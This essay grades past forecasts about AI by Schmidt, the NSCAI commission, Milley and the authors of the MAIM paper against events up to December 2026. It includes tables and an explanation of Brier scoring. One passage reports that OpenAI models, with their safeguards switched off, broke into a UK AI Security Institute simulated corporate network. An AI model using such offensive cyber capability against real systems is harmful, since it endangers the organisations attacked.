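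Other laboratories may be further along. Sholto Douglas, an engineer at Anthropic, said that 18 months earlier he had written code line by line, and that models could now do one or two days' work alone, like a junior colleague (Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停*, 2026). That comparison suggests the models still need supervision.

| Who and when | Claim | When it falls due | Status in December 2026 |
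|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission draft, January 2021 | More general AI is "decades away and in no way guaranteed" | Fails if AGI arrives before about 2041 | Open, but looks too cautious |
| SCSP, January 2025 | "The next level of AGI" within the year | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Schmidt, April 2025 | AI "at tippy top of graduate math programs" | April 2026 | Borne out, perhaps a few months late |
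| Schmidt, April 2025 | AGI "within three to five years" | April 2030 | Open |
| Schmidt, April 2025 | Superintelligence "within six years" | April 2031 | Open |

### What was supposed to follow

Schmidt predicted that "the vast majority of programmers will be replaced by AI programmers" by April 2026. This was a claim about jobs as well as ability, and it failed. He was largely right about ability, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but people still direct and check it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study which found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human reviewers couldn't keep up.

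Schmidt has since described a different outcome. According to LatestLY's *Eric Schmidt on AI Coding*, he said that the best programmers now direct the AI that writes code instead of writing it themselves, and that the most skilled will become ten times more valuable. In October 2026 he guessed that a company of 10,000 people has "a couple of thousand people who you don't need" (Fore 2026, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*). His example was the people who plan, coordinate and pass information around, and he set no deadline this time.

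The Pentagon mostly missed the commission's goal for 2025, which NSCAI's *Chapter 3* defines as troops having what they needed for "ubiquitous AI integration in training, exercises, and operations". In August 2024, with 16 months left, Schmidt, who had chaired the commission, wrote with Milley that the military "has not yet embraced artificial intelligence" (Milley and Schmidt). The Pentagon gave its staff a general AI platform, GenAI.mil, only in December 2025. Access to a chatbot meets part of the definition, but the three weeks left in the year were too short to make AI ubiquitous in training and operations. In September 2026, Hegseth was still planning a new command to get around the slow buying system.

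In 2021, some of the commissioners, including Schmidt, estimated that China was only a few years from overtaking the United States in technical capability, according to FedScoop. More than five years later this hadn't happened, at least in the best models. On 22 October 2026, Schmidt put China about six months behind (China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型*, 2026).

NSCAI's *Final Report* was more careful. It said that China could overtake the United States "in the next decade" if trends didn't change, so the forecast runs until 2031. It is almost impossible to refute, because Washington did try to change the trends, with chip controls among other things. If the United States still leads in 2031, the commissioners can say that the country listened, since one purpose of such a warning is to prevent what it predicts.

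Estimates of the American lead are a poor basis for scoring anyone's forecasts, because they disagree so much about the past. Schmidt told his audience in October that a year or two earlier the gap had been one to two years, whereas Wildeford and Delaney put it at a steady six months. Both can be right only if they measure different things, such as the time between comparable releases or the quality of models in daily use.

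Schmidt has nearly reversed another of his expectations. In February 2023 he, Kissinger and Huttenlocher expected a few companies and superpowers to control the largest models for the next decade. The largest models are still in few hands. But in October 2026 Schmidt predicted, again without giving a date, that most countries would end up using Chinese AI, which he called cheaper and quicker to deploy. Many Chinese models are also free to download.

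Most of Milley and Schmidt's military forecasts are too vague to judge. They wrote that "the first phase of any war will likely be led by ground robots", but gave no year. The American war against Iran in 2026 doesn't fit that forecast, since accounts of it focus on missiles, cheap drones and AI targeting, though a defender could say that they meant later wars.

More specifically, they expected the next major conflict to bring the "wholesale integration of AI into every aspect of military planning and execution". If the war with Iran counts as that conflict, they were partly right. Central Command used a language model to help choose targets, which gave AI a large role in one aspect of planning, but this doesn't show whether AI was integrated into logistics, training or the decisions of senior commanders.

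Their safest forecast was that Beijing was "unlikely to launch a full attack on [Taiwan] in the next few years". It has held for 28 months, but it deserves little credit, because China hadn't invaded in the previous 75 years either and anyone who expected no change would have made the same forecast.

Hendrycks and colleagues made the boldest claim about relations between states when they wrote in the abstract of their March 2025 paper that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". If that were true, fear of sabotage should be slowing somebody's AI development, but there has been no public sign of it. American and Chinese companies kept training larger models, and when the two governments talked in the autumn of 2026, they set up a channel for reporting accidents and didn't bargain over threats to each other's laboratories.

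One of the paper's premises, the "relative ease" of sabotaging an AI project, has fared better, because AI has made hacking easier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The stronger model succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). No model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

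The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were fighting back. A leading laboratory has a security team, which can use the same models to find the laboratory's weak points. The test supports the claim that states could sabotage one another's AI projects more easily than before. It doesn't show whether they would, or whether fear of sabotage would lead anyone to stop racing.

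| Who and when | Claim | When it falls due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Work, March 2021 | Defence and intelligence agencies "must be AI-ready" | End of 2025 | A goal, mostly missed |
| Schmidt and other commissioners, 2021 | China will overtake the US in a few years | About 2025 | Failed for the best models |
| NSCAI, March 2021 | China could lead AI "in the next decade" if trends continue | 2031 | Open, and conditional |
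| Milley and Schmidt, August 2024 | "Wholesale integration of AI" into military planning | The next major conflict | Partly borne out |
| Milley and Schmidt, August 2024 | Ground robots will lead the first phase of any war | None | Too vague to score |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025 | MAIM "already describes" relations between AI powers | March 2025 | Not borne out |
| Schmidt, April 2025 | AI will replace "the vast majority of programmers" | April 2026 | Failed |

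### How much the score is worth

Events have settled four of the predictions. The one that came true was about what AI could do, and the three that failed were about its effects on jobs or on states. The pattern is plausible, because a laboratory can improve a model in months while companies, armies and governments take years to change. But four predictions are a very small sample, and not a random one, since Schmidt was involved in all of them. Even if they had been chosen at random from everything these authors have predicted, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from under 1 percent to about 81 percent.

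Scorers who quote *Superintelligence Strategy* accurately can still reach different verdicts, depending on which sentence they choose. The abstract says MAIM "already describes" the situation, the executive summary says the world is "already approaching" something like it, and the introduction says only that it "could emerge". The first claim was wrong about 2025, the second is arguable, and the third can't be proved wrong.

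News reports are selective too, so readers of different articles about the same interview may have different forecasts to check. Schmidt gave a long interview to Norway's sovereign wealth fund in the autumn of 2026. Fore's article in Fortune reported the interview's prediction about unnecessary staff, while a Ukrainian site reported its forecast that AGI was five to ten years away, which the site attributed to experts (InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе*, 2026).

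If the Ukrainian paraphrase is accurate, Schmidt's forecast for AGI has moved later. In April 2025 he expected it between 2028 and 2030. LatestLY reported that he named 2029. Five to ten years from October 2026 means 2031 to 2036, which is later than the date he had earlier given for superintelligence, even though AI had improved enormously in between. His standard for AGI may have risen. In the same interview he reportedly said that a model trained on all the mathematics known in 1902 couldn't have discovered general relativity, a test that hardly any human mathematician could pass, and that the real breakthrough would come when AI could carry patterns from one field into another.

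It also isn't always clear that the forecasts are Schmidt's own. He introduced the one about programmers with "We believe, as an industry". He called the dates for AGI and superintelligence the San Francisco Consensus, joking that everyone who believed them lived there and that there might be something in the water. In *The San Francisco Consensus*, he says many experts believe superintelligence is two to five years away. He was still telling a Paris conference about the consensus on 9 July 2025 (Sadki, 2025, *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*), and the next month he and Xu warned against obsessing over superhuman AI. Reporting what an industry thinks isn't dishonest, but it means he will look far-sighted if the consensus proves right and can say he was only passing it on if it proves wrong.

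Early scores are also biased against forecasters, because the predictions with the shortest deadlines come due first and these tend to be the boldest. A website that grades what it calls the loudest public forecasts about AI had settled five of its 12 by August 2026, and only one had come true (AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). The failures included forecasts that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The other seven were not yet due. A forecast made in 2025 that AGI would take five years cannot have failed yet, and it could only have been scored a success by now if AGI had arrived early.

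These forecasts would be easier to judge if they had all included probabilities. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If AI surpasses every human expert before 2029, Erdil's 20 percent will score (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, and a forecast of 60 percent, which would fit Kokotajlo's view, will score 0.16. If it doesn't, they will score 0.04 and 0.36. Averaged over many such questions, the scores show whose judgement to trust. Schmidt said "we will have" AGI, without giving a probability. If that is read as certainty, it will score either 0, the best possible, or 1, the worst. He probably didn't mean it as certainty, but the talk doesn't make clear whether he meant 95 percent or 55 percent.
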